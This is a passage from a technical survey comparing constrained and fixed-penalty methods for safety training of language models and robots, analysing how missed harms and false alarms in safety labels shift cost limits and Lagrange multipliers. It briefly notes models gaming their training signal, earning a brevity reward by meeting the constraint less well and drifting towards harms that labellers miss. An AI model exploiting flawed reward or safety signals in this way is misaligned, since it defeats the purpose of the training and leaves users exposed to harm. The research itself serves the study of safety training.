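| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained, mixed | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained, separate | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
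| Constrained, PPO with a critic | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

The gap between mixed and separate normalisation was largest in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers averaged 120 tokens (word fragments) with mixed normalisation and 257 with separate normalisation, and many more were wrong with mixed normalisation. The model was earning the reward for brevity by meeting the constraint less well.

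### One false alarm in a group of eight

These experiments tested how well the multipliers work, not what happens when labels are wrong. Suppose a model writes eight harmless responses and a labeller flags one of them by mistake. The average cost is $1/8 = 0.125$, and the spread is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} = 0.33$. Separate normalisation gives the flagged response a cost score of

$$\frac{1-0.125}{0.33} = 2.65.$$

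If the reward has a spread of 1, the weight is 1, and reward and cost are uncorrelated, mixed normalisation divides by a shared spread of $\sqrt{1 + 0.109} = 1.05$. The false alarm then lowers the response's score by $0.875/1.05 = 0.83$. With separate normalisation, the same wrong label lowers the score about three times as much.

That can change whether training encourages or discourages a response. If the flagged response is one standard deviation more helpful than average, separate normalisation scores it at $1 - 2.65 = -1.65$, so training discourages one of the best responses in the group. Mixed normalisation scores it at about 0.13 (reward and cost are slightly correlated in this example), so training still encourages it a little.

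In the constrained design, the dual update can offset part of this magnification. If every flag counts three times as much, measured cost falls faster and λ settles at a lower value. But the magnification varies with the number of flags in a group: the difference in cost score between flagged and unflagged responses is 3.0 when one of eight responses is flagged and 2.0 when four are. Flags on harmless prompts are all false alarms and usually occur alone, while real harms on dangerous prompts often come several to a group. Separate normalisation therefore gives extra weight to the flags most likely to be wrong, and a single λ can't correct that. With a fixed weight instead of λ, the uniform part of the magnification remains too.

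When labellers miss harms, however, normalisation restores part of the lost penalty. Rad and colleagues show that, after normalisation, the average difference in score between good and bad responses is $(1-\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, where σ is the spread of the noisy labels. Missed harms lower σ as well as the numerator, so the difference shrinks less than it would without the division. If 4% of responses are harmful and labellers miss 40% of those, the penalty in a very large group falls to 77% of its full strength rather than 60%. In groups of eight it falls to 61%, because most groups with any flagged response have only one, and their spread is the same however many harms labellers miss elsewhere.

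Mixed normalisation can magnify false alarms too. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, trained a model to zoom in on parts of an image and charged it a small price for each unhelpful zoom. They proved that when every response in a group is correct and only the number of unhelpful zooms differs, mixed normalisation cancels the price completely. A price of 0.001 has the same effect as a price of 1. Their remedy is to normalise the reward but only subtract the average from the price, without dividing. Applied to the false alarm, the three methods give these penalties:

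| Method | Rewards vary (spread 1), λ = 1 | Rewards tied, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed normalisation | 0.83 | 2.65 |
| Separate normalisation | 2.65 | 0.03 |
| Cost centred but not divided | 0.88 | 0.01 |

So mixed normalisation is the gentler method only when the rewards in a group differ. Rewards often tie when success is rare, since all eight attempts at a hard task may fail. These ties probably also explain a result from the grid test, where Girgis and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. Under mixed normalisation, a lava weight of just 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely, and raising the weight further changed little.

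In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), small bonuses for accurate predictions caused training to collapse in tasks where agents rarely succeeded, and whether it collapsed depended on the division by the spread alone. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) notes that dropping groups in which every attempt fails can also prevent the collapse. For safety labels, removing the division or dropping those groups would stop a single false alarm from dominating what the agent learns from a group of failed attempts.

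In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced standard deviations with ranks when training a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. On their scale from −1 to 1, a lone false alarm would get a cost score of 1 instead of 2.65. However, they don't use ranks for safety. If a safety judge flags a violation, the conversation loses all credit for good care and gets a fixed negative score. This rule prevents good care from offsetting a real violation, but also from offsetting a false alarm.

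### Separate normalisation with learned costs

*SafeDojo* (2026) normalises reward and cost separately and uses a network to predict the cost. It trains a robot arm on imagined outcomes generated by a video model, and a small network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. On held-out imagined data, this network ranked a randomly chosen contact step above a contact-free one 91% to 97% of the time. In one set of simulated tasks, the trained robot finished without a collision in 53.25% of attempts, compared with 45% for the best competing method.

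The cost of an attempt in SafeDojo is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If one step of a safe attempt is wrongly scored 1 instead of 0, the attempt's cost rises by $1/16 \approx 0.06$, almost a third of the limit of 0.2. The same mistake would add only about 0.004 if the cost were averaged over all of the roughly 270 steps. Averaging only the highest probabilities can therefore magnify a wrong label before the costs are normalised.

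The researchers also froze the multiplier in a test on a single task. Safe success fell only from 48% to 46%, and task success rose from 60% to 68%. The multiplier's starting value had a much larger effect. Safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time for a bad starting value to be corrected, so a constrained system behaves much like a fixed-penalty one in runs this short.

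### Outputs that are separate in name only

All these methods assume that the cost and the reward measure different things. That may not be true when one network produces both. ArmoRM, a reward model for language models, has 19 outputs with names such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "honesty". On a mixed sample of responses from HH-RLHF, its safety and helpfulness scores had a rank correlation of about 0.7, and the correlation between safety and honesty was even higher.

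Suppose a designer uses helpfulness as the reward and the negative of the safety score as the cost. If their ordinary correlation is −0.7, then after separate normalisation the cost is

$$Z_C = -0.7\,Z_R + 0.71\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of the cost that is unrelated to helpfulness, scaled to a spread of 1. The combined score becomes

$$Z_R - \lambda Z_C = (1+0.7\lambda)\,Z_R - 0.71\lambda\,E.$$

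At λ = 1, the weight on helpfulness is 1.7 and the weight on the distinct part of harm is 0.71. Raising λ to enforce safety also raises the weight on helpfulness. An error in the helpfulness labels that shifts both outputs would affect both the reward and the constraint.

Safety and helpfulness scores can be highly correlated even when the network distinguishes the two, because good responses are often both safe and helpful. ArmoRM's safety output scores the refusal higher in most pairs where one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. Training a separate cost model, as Safe RLHF does, removes the shared network but not the correlation in the responses. To find out whether a cost adds anything to the reward, a designer has to test it on responses that are equally helpful but differ in harm.

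## What happens when language models are trained each way?

Language models have no built-in record of true harm, as robot simulators do, so researchers have to measure it using people, another language model or a learned cost model, and all three make mistakes. Unlike most robot benchmarks, however, the language-model studies use cost models trained on real human labels, including their errors.

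### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai and colleagues brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models in 2023. They started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds.

In each round, the current model writes three to six responses to each prompt. Crowdworkers label each response "safe" or "unsafe", then rank the responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from the harm rankings and the safe/unsafe labels together. If response $a$ is more harmful than response $b$, its loss is

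$$-\ln\sigma(C_a - C_b)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_a C_a)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_b C_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C$ is the cost model's score, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled "unsafe" and $-1$ for one labelled "safe". The first term is small when $a$ scores well above $b$. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of responses labelled "unsafe" above zero and those labelled "safe" below it.

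Dai and colleagues then trained the policy to maximise average reward while keeping average cost under a limit, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. They wanted every response to have a cost below zero, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for each response.

The dual update uses a moving average of the cost scores, $\bar C$, and changes the logarithm of λ:

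$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d).$$

The extra λ on the right makes the multiplier change faster when it is already high. With the later rounds' step size of 0.04, an average cost 5 above the limit raises λ by 22% if λ is 1, but by only 2% if λ is 0.1. If missed harms let λ fall to 0.1, returning to 1 would take more than 40 updates at that excess. If false alarms held the average cost 5 above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to 6.3 in five updates and to about 1,750 in seven. The reward would then carry almost no weight, because the training code divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. The published formula has no cap on λ.

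### The labels set the limit

Only the safe/unsafe labels determine where zero is, so biased labels move the limit itself. Suppose the label terms alone set the scores, and a certain kind of response is truly harmful with probability $p$. With correct labels, its cost is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. With missed-harm rate α and false-alarm rate β, the cost is zero at

$$p = \frac{0.5-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

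If labellers miss 40% of harms, the zero point (the probability of harm at which a response's cost is zero) rises to 83%, so a response that is 80% likely to be harmful has a negative cost. If they instead label 20% of safe responses as harmful, the zero point falls to 37.5%. It doesn't change if the two error rates are equal and below one half. If labellers miss more than half of one kind of harm, even responses that are certain to be harmful in that way get a negative cost. This lowers the average cost, which lets the model produce more of other harms and still meet the constraint.

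False alarms can also make a limit of −3 impossible for any policy to meet. On this scale, −3 corresponds to a 4.7% probability of an "unsafe" label. If labellers flag more than 4.7% of safe responses, no response can score that low.

Real scores don't follow this scale exactly, because the ranking term spreads them out. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cost of −12.5 for a released Safe RLHF model. On this scale, that would mean about four harmful responses in a million, yet 9% of the model's responses had a positive cost. The calculation therefore shows which way label errors move the limit, but not exactly how far.

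### What the comparisons isolate

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after three rounds. When people compared responses, the final model's Elo rating for harmlessness was 238 points higher than Alpaca-7B's, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, and its helpfulness rating was 364 points higher. Each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so these gains reflect the whole procedure and not just the constraint.

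Dai and colleagues also ran three comparisons that change one or more parts of the method:

| Alternative to Safe RLHF | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | Labels, networks and objective | More helpful than Alpaca-7B, but a much smaller gain in harmlessness than Safe RLHF |
| Fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Objective only | The extremes sacrificed one quality for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF |
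| Scores from a plain safety classifier | Cost model only | A much smaller gain in harmlessness |

The first comparison comes closest to testing the single learned reward with real human labels. Crowdworkers agreed less often when they gave one overall preference, so noisier labels may explain some of the result. The lack of a cost model or of a constraint may also explain some of it.

The fixed-weight comparison is cleaner. Its result is surprising at first because, in theory, some fixed weight has the same optimum as the constraint. The best weight may lie between the ones tested. A changing multiplier can also help in a short run by penalizing harm heavily early on and less later. Neither explanation involves resistance to label errors.

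The classifier result suggests that harm rankings are useful in addition to safe/unsafe labels. A classifier trained only on those labels isn't directly taught which of two harmful responses is worse, and a model that still gives many harmful answers needs that information to improve.

GPT-4 judged all three comparisons, and AI judges don't always separate helpfulness from harmlessness. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had the smaller GPT-4o-mini rate responses for both qualities. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from learned reward and cost models. If GPT-4 has the same tendency, some of the measured gain in harmlessness may be a gain in general quality. All the Safe RLHF experiments started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and none deliberately added label errors.

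### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

Peng and colleagues object to constraining the average cost even when the cost model is right. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". A yes/no cost is less vulnerable to it, because a safe answer can't score below zero and the average cost is the harm rate.

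In one set of experiments, Llama-3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, far below zero, but 23% of its responses still had a positive cost.

Rectified Policy Optimization replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. A response with a cost of zero or less contributes only its reward, while one with a positive cost also gets a penalty weighted by λ. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average positive cost. It never falls, but it has a maximum.

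| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | Rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | Rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The scores in the third column come from the same cost model that guided the rectified training, so they can't reveal harms that the model misses. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, and it also favours the rectified method. Its percentages aren't directly comparable with the cost model's because it judged mostly different prompts.

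Rectification changes the effect of label errors. Suppose the answer with a cost of −10 is actually harmful, but the cost model misses this. Under an average constraint, its negative cost also offsets the cost of 5 given to the other harmful answer. The rectified method also fails to penalise the mislabelled answer, but it still penalises the one with a cost of 5.

However, false alarms do more damage because safe answers can no longer offset them. λ never falls, so even infrequent false alarms will eventually raise it to its cap if they continue. The method then acts like a fixed penalty on positive costs, whose strength depends on the cap the designer chose.

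### A fixed penalty that switches on at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit but drop the changing multiplier. Their policy maximises

$$J_R - w\max(0,\; J_C - d).$$

This hinge penalty is zero up to the limit and then grows in proportion to the excess. Breaking the limit can raise the reward by at most its full range, so the excess can be at most that range divided by the penalty weight $w$. With a range of 1 and a weight of 50, for example, the excess is at most 0.02. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, though in practice they choose a moderate weight by experiment.

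If $w$ is above λ*, the policy stops exactly at the limit, because each further unit of cost loses more than it gains. The hinge then behaves like a constraint. If $w$ is too small, or if no policy can meet the limit, it behaves like an ordinary fixed penalty. Here is the earlier $\sqrt{J}$ example with a 4% limit and a hinge weight of 5, twice the λ* for correct labels:

| Label errors | Constrained: true harm | Fixed penalty (w = 2.5): true harm | Hinge (w = 5): true harm | Hinge: return |
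|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| α = 0.4, β = 0 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.258 |
| α = 0, β = 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| α = 0, β = 0.05 | No solution | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.105 |

Missed harms loosen the hinge penalty's limit just as they loosen a constraint's, and the penalty is zero whenever measured cost is below the limit. With 5% false alarms, the penalty is never zero, but its weight stays at 5, so the policy loses about half of its return. A constraint would push the return towards zero. The hinge penalty depends only on the current measured cost, so it recovers as soon as someone fixes the labels.

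The fixed weight becomes a disadvantage when labellers miss nearly all harms. With OpenAI's Moderation API, which missed 95% of harms, a constraint would still limit truly harmful responses to 79%, because its weight λ could rise to about 12. A hinge penalty with a fixed weight of 5 would be too weak to achieve even that, and every response would be harmful.

Noise affects the hinge penalty too, because each update estimates from a small sample whether the policy is over the limit. At exactly 4% true harm, the penalty would apply in about half of updates. With a weight of 50 and 2,400 responses per update, the policy would settle at about 3.4% harm, where the penalty applies just often enough to balance the effect of the reward. A larger weight therefore makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires.

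Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a safe/unsafe classifier. They argue that rankings can raise a safe response's cost above zero if it is slightly more harmful than other safe responses, and that the comparisons outweigh the labels because $k$ responses provide $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels.

The loss that Dai and colleagues published avoids this imbalance by including both responses' labels with every comparison, which gives two label terms for each ranking term. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response reaches zero. Each comparison with a safer response pushes it up with a force of at most ½, while its label in that comparison pushes it down with a force of ½. If the labels are correct and the model can give each response its own score, no safe response can settle above zero. One can still end up there if a label is wrong or if the network reacts to alarming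 words.

Their measurements do suggest many false alarms. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 as safe. The new classifier accepted 786, and human experts confirmed 714 of these. The older cost model must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 88% of the safe responses. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that a Safe RLHF cost model accepted 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses. The two groups used different prompts, and may also have scaled the scores or set the cut-off differently.

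People compared the finished models on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the hinge-trained model to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The two models differ in both cost model and penalty, so the result doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' poor result with a plain classifier. Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on 2,500 responses, including some chosen because they were harmless but contained sensitive words. That careful selection may matter more than the form of the loss.

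### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, added a multiplier to it. They still train reward and cost models first, and use reward minus λ times cost to decide which response in each pair is better. After DPO training on those pairs, a dual update adjusts λ and the process repeats. With a cost limit of 0, their results on prompts from BeaverTails were:

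| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it earns the most reward within the limit. But this is another case of safety compensation, because the costs of individual responses vary so widely around the average of −0.58 that nearly half are positive if they follow a bell curve. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven, because that model started from Alpaca-7B and the others from Llama-2-7B.

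*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains without the reward model, the cost model and the multiplier. It starts with pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness and labels each response safe or unsafe. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps their ranking. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It also adds a margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same loss follows from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response. As the penalty grows, the solution approaches one that forbids unsafe responses altogether. Swapping and dropping pairs has much the same effect as a huge penalty, but avoids the numerical instability that such a penalty would cause in training.

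SafeDPO has no λ to oscillate and no limit on average harm that false alarms could make impossible to meet. But a single wrong label can put a training pair in the wrong order. If labellers miss the harm in the more helpful response, the pair stays in its original order and teaches the model to prefer the harmful response. If they wrongly flag a safe, helpful response, the model learns to prefer a less helpful one. Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO reaches nearly 100% safety but gives more conservative answers.

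Pairs with two harmful responses are also a risk. If labellers miss 10% of harms at random, they will miss exactly one of the two in 18% of these pairs. SafeDPO then keeps the pair and treats the missed response as safe. The AI judge used by Kumar and colleagues rated both responses harmful in about 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. At that rate, SafeDPO would train the model to prefer one harmful response over another in nearly 15% of all pairs, almost as many as the 16% with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

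A single safety margin can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that look safe on average can remain relatively unsafe in a few categories, and gives each category its own adaptive margin. This addresses uneven performance, but it can't reveal a category whose harms the labellers miss.

### Choosing λ after training

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. In the simplest version, the model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They choose λ using a small set of prompts. Raising λ never raises the expected cost in their formula, so they can repeatedly halve the range of possible values until they find the limit.

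For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit, while larger ones made responses less helpful and only slightly safer. When scored by learned reward and cost models, the method had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the techniques that don't retrain the language model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall.

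Since λ stays fixed after the search, it can't oscillate or keep rising in response to false alarms. The search also has an upper bound, so a limit that can't be met gives the largest allowed λ instead of an infinite one. Missed harms still loosen the limit, because the search relies on the cost model. But if someone later corrects the cost model, they can rerun the search without retraining the language model.

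### Separate judgements, one objective

Some developers collect helpfulness and safety judgements separately, then combine them without a constraint. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a case where people had to set the weights between separate models by hand. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which an AI judge scored helpfulness using one prompt and safety, from 1 to 5, using another. For each safety prompt, the developers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They kept a pair only if the best score was above 3 and the scores differed by at least 1. They then trained the model on the helpfulness and safety pairs using DPO, with no cost limit.

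The minimum score excludes pairs in which the judge correctly scores both responses as harmful. But choosing the highest-scoring response also favours responses that the judge has scored too high. Suppose all eight responses to a dangerous prompt are harmful, and each independently has a 10% chance of getting a passing score. At least one will pass in 57% of cases, and the model will then learn to prefer a harmful response.

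Training with an explicit constraint can be difficult. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. Annotators focused on different parts of the images and gave inconsistent safety labels, so the researchers added grades for minor, moderate and severe harm. Training was very unstable, and when it stalled, they often couldn't tell whether the labels, the settings or the constraint itself was the cause. To steady training, they added a bound on the constraint's budget. They report that the final method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

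Graded labels also changed the errors of a separate safety filter trained on the same data, cutting the false-alarm rate from 47% to 20% but raising the missed-harm rate from 7% to 13%. A cost model with the same change in errors would be much less likely to make a limit impossible to meet, but more likely to let harm through.

### A test with flipped labels

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the safety preferences in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on the corrupted data and tested them on clean data. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the share of flipped labels rose, while versions designed for noisy labels declined less.

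The best method at every noise level used a separate cost model from the Safe RLHF project to set how strongly training favored each response. It also trained the language model to be robust to small changes in the parameters most closely linked to safety. Its success is weaker evidence for keeping safety separate than it seems, because the cost model was trained on the original labels, so the flipped labels didn't affect its safety information. The method also had no cost limit or multiplier. In a test without flipped labels, adding the same cost model to ordinary DPO reduced unsafe responses from 26.6% to 18.4%, so part of the method's advantage may be unrelated to noise.

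Random flips are also milder than many real labelling errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises earlier research for assuming a fixed flip rate, and models errors that are more likely in some cases than in others, but it covers general preferences, not harm labels. The experiment missing from robot control also seems to be missing for language models. For Safe RLHF, it would mean flipping safe/unsafe labels, which would test the limit directly, training a cost model on them, and using that cost model to train one language model with a constraint and another with a fixed penalty.

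## How can each design be protected against bad labels?

A designer who knows how often labels are wrong can calculate the average effect of the errors and correct for it. If the error rates are uncertain, the designer can leave a margin, train on cleaner labels or limit how far the Lagrange multiplier moves. Nearly all of these protections require some labels that people have checked carefully.

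### Correcting for known error rates

Under a constraint, label errors shift the limit on true harm. To shift it back, the designer sets the measured limit to the rate the labels would show for a policy with a true harm rate of exactly $d$:

$$d' = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,d.$$

Under a fixed penalty, label errors multiply the weight by $1-\alpha-\beta$, so the designer divides $w$ by the same number.

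On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier with $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.02$ and $d = 0.04$, the corrected limit is $0.02 + 0.58 \times 0.04 = 0.0432$, and the corrected weight is $2.5/0.58 = 4.31$. Both give a true harm rate of 0.04 if the designer has the error rates right. The table shows what happens if one of them is really something else:

| Actual error rates | Constrained: true harm | Penalised: true harm |
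|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4, β = 0.02 (as assumed) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| β is really 0.03 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| β is really 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| α is really 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| α is really 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.029 |

A mistake of one percentage point in $\beta$ changes the constrained policy's harm by about 40% and barely affects the penalised policy. The penalty is more sensitive to mistakes in $\alpha$, but it takes a ten-point mistake to do this much damage. The penalty's figures also assume that the designer knew 2.5 was the right weight for clean labels. A designer who tunes the weight until measured harm reaches 0.0432 will get the constraint's results.

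Correcting for label errors can make an impossible limit achievable. Llama Guard 2 flagged 11% of safe responses and missed 13% of harmful ones. Even a model that gave only safe responses would therefore exceed a 4% limit on flagged responses. Correcting for both errors raises that limit to 14%, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 4%. But if the false-flag rate $\beta$ is really 10% or 12%, a model at the corrected limit will have a true harm rate of 5.2% or 2.7%.

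To estimate $\beta$, people check a sample of cases and count how many of the safe ones the labeller flagged. Estimating a $\beta$ of 0.02 to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

checked safe cases. Even then, the true harm rate in the example could be anywhere from 3.2% to 4.8%. Estimating $\alpha$ to within five points takes only about 370 harmful cases, but if 4% of responses are harmful, finding that many at random means checking over 9,000 responses.

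People who use language models to judge other models have the same problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recovers the true rate by subtracting $\beta$ from the measured rate and dividing by $1-\alpha-\beta$, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which cases to check to make the interval as short as possible.

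The correction becomes unstable when $1-\alpha-\beta$ is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For OpenAI's Moderation API, this value is 0.048 and the corrected limit is 0.39%. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.4% instead of 0.2%, no policy can meet the limit.

The same paper notes that reusing error rates from one model for another assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Training easily breaks this assumption, because each update changes the model slightly and the policy can drift towards harms that the labeller misses. The designer therefore has to keep checking new responses during training.

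If a robot gets a safety label at every step, the correction must also be applied at every step, because longer episodes collect more false alarms. With 2% false alarms, the warehouse robot's 100-step route had a measured cost of 3.96, and its safe 400-step detour had a measured cost of 8. Subtracting 0.02 per step and dividing the result by 0.98 gives the true costs of 2 and 0. This correction works for both designs.

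### Why the fairness correction is more forgiving

Lamy and colleagues tested their correction for fairness limits by multiplying the permitted difference between groups by $1-\alpha-\beta$ and then training an ordinary fair classifier.

In one test, classifiers predicted which of 7,918 people with criminal convictions would reoffend. The researchers flipped the recorded race in 15% of cases. A classifier trained on these records without correction broke the fairness limit by a wide margin when they measured fairness with the true records. The corrected classifier came close to the limit and made slightly more prediction errors than one trained on correct records. A method that first tried to repair the records lost much more accuracy.

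Another test, on predicting who would pass the bar exam, used deliberately wrong estimates of the noise rate, and the corrected classifier's results changed little. A harm limit would be more sensitive to such errors, because its correction also adds $\beta$. With the error rates from the $\sqrt{J}$ example, misjudging $\beta$ by one percentage point would change a permitted group difference of 0.04 by less than 0.001, but it would change the true harm rate by more than 0.016.

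### Requiring a margin

A policy can also pass a safety check by luck, because the check covers only a sample of its behaviour. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside before training. During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin. The finished model then answers the $m$ reserved prompts and passes only if

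$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le d,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of the answers and $s$ is their standard deviation. The factor $t$ depends on how much risk the designer accepts. For a 10% risk and a large sample, it is about 1.28. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can go back to an earlier model.

The researchers prove that the chance of returning a model over the limit is at most the accepted risk, if the prompts in use resemble those in the test. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an accepted risk of 10%, none of the returned models was over the limit. If the real failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials. However, every model passed the final test, so the trials show that the training margin worked but not that the test can catch an unsafe model.

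They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, with one run of each method per limit. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 46% of comparisons for harmlessness and lost 29%. It also won more often than it lost on helpfulness, so the margin did not make the model less useful in that test.

None of this protects against biased labels, because the test takes its costs from the cost model. Suppose a harmful response costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, the limit is 4%, and the cost model misses 40% of harmful responses. With 4,000 test responses, a model can pass with a measured harm rate of 3.6%, when its true rate is 6.0%. With 40,000 responses, the margin below the limit shrinks, so a model with a true rate of 6.5% can pass. Recursive constraint estimation, which averages noisy measurements over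 many updates, has the same weakness.

Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns only from comparisons of which response is more harmful, without the safe/unsafe terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. The test can establish with high confidence that the average score is below zero, but the labels don't determine how harmful a response with a score of zero is.

### Planning for the worst case

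A wider margin can cover label errors if the designer can put bounds on the error rates. Suppose checks show that $\alpha$ is between 0.35 and 0.45 and $\beta$ is between 0.015 and 0.025. The most dangerous combination for a constraint is the highest $\alpha$ with the lowest $\beta$, which gives a limit of $0.015 + 0.535 \times 0.04 = 0.0364$. True harm then can't exceed 4% for any rates in those ranges. If the real rates are in the middle of the ranges, true harm is 2.8% and the return on the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier is 0.168, compared with 0.200 for a perfect correction.

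The worst case for the penalty is when both rates are at their highest, which gives a weight of $2.5/0.525 = 4.76$. With that weight, true harm is 3.3% and the return is 0.181 at the middle rates. The penalty gives up less reward for the same protection than the constraint does, again provided that 2.5 was the right weight for clean labels.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of planning for the worst case. The first needs only an upper bound on the share of people recorded in the wrong group, and requires fairness for every distribution within that distance of the recorded one. The second uses a small checked dataset to estimate how often members of each recorded group belong to each true group, and considers only group assignments that fit those estimates.

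The tests of both worst-case methods used census and credit-card data, with wrong group records for between 10% and 50% of people. A method with an ordinary constraint satisfied it on the recorded groups, but violations on the true groups grew as the records got worse. Both worst-case methods met the true constraints on average at every noise level. They made more prediction errors than the ordinary method, and the one that used only an upper bound generally made the most.

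A harm limit would have to be even stricter if the designer knew only the overall error rate. At a true harm rate of 4%, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.02$, about 3.5% of all labels are wrong. If all of those errors could be missed harms, the measured rate would have to stay below about 0.5%. No policy could meet that limit, because false alarms alone come to 2%. The designer therefore needs separate estimates of the missed-harm and false-alarm rates.

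Robust constrained reinforcement learning usually protects against changes in the environment, not against bad labels. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) require the constraint to hold even if the environment behaves differently from the one in training. In one version, each action has a small chance of leading to any state, including the worst one. Their method met its constraints under these conditions in several small simulated tasks, while the ordinary primal-dual method didn't. But the method only varies which state follows an action, and the signal used by the constraint stays fixed. If a sensor never records contact with people, preparing for more slippery floors won't make the constraint count that contact.

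### Training on cleaner labels

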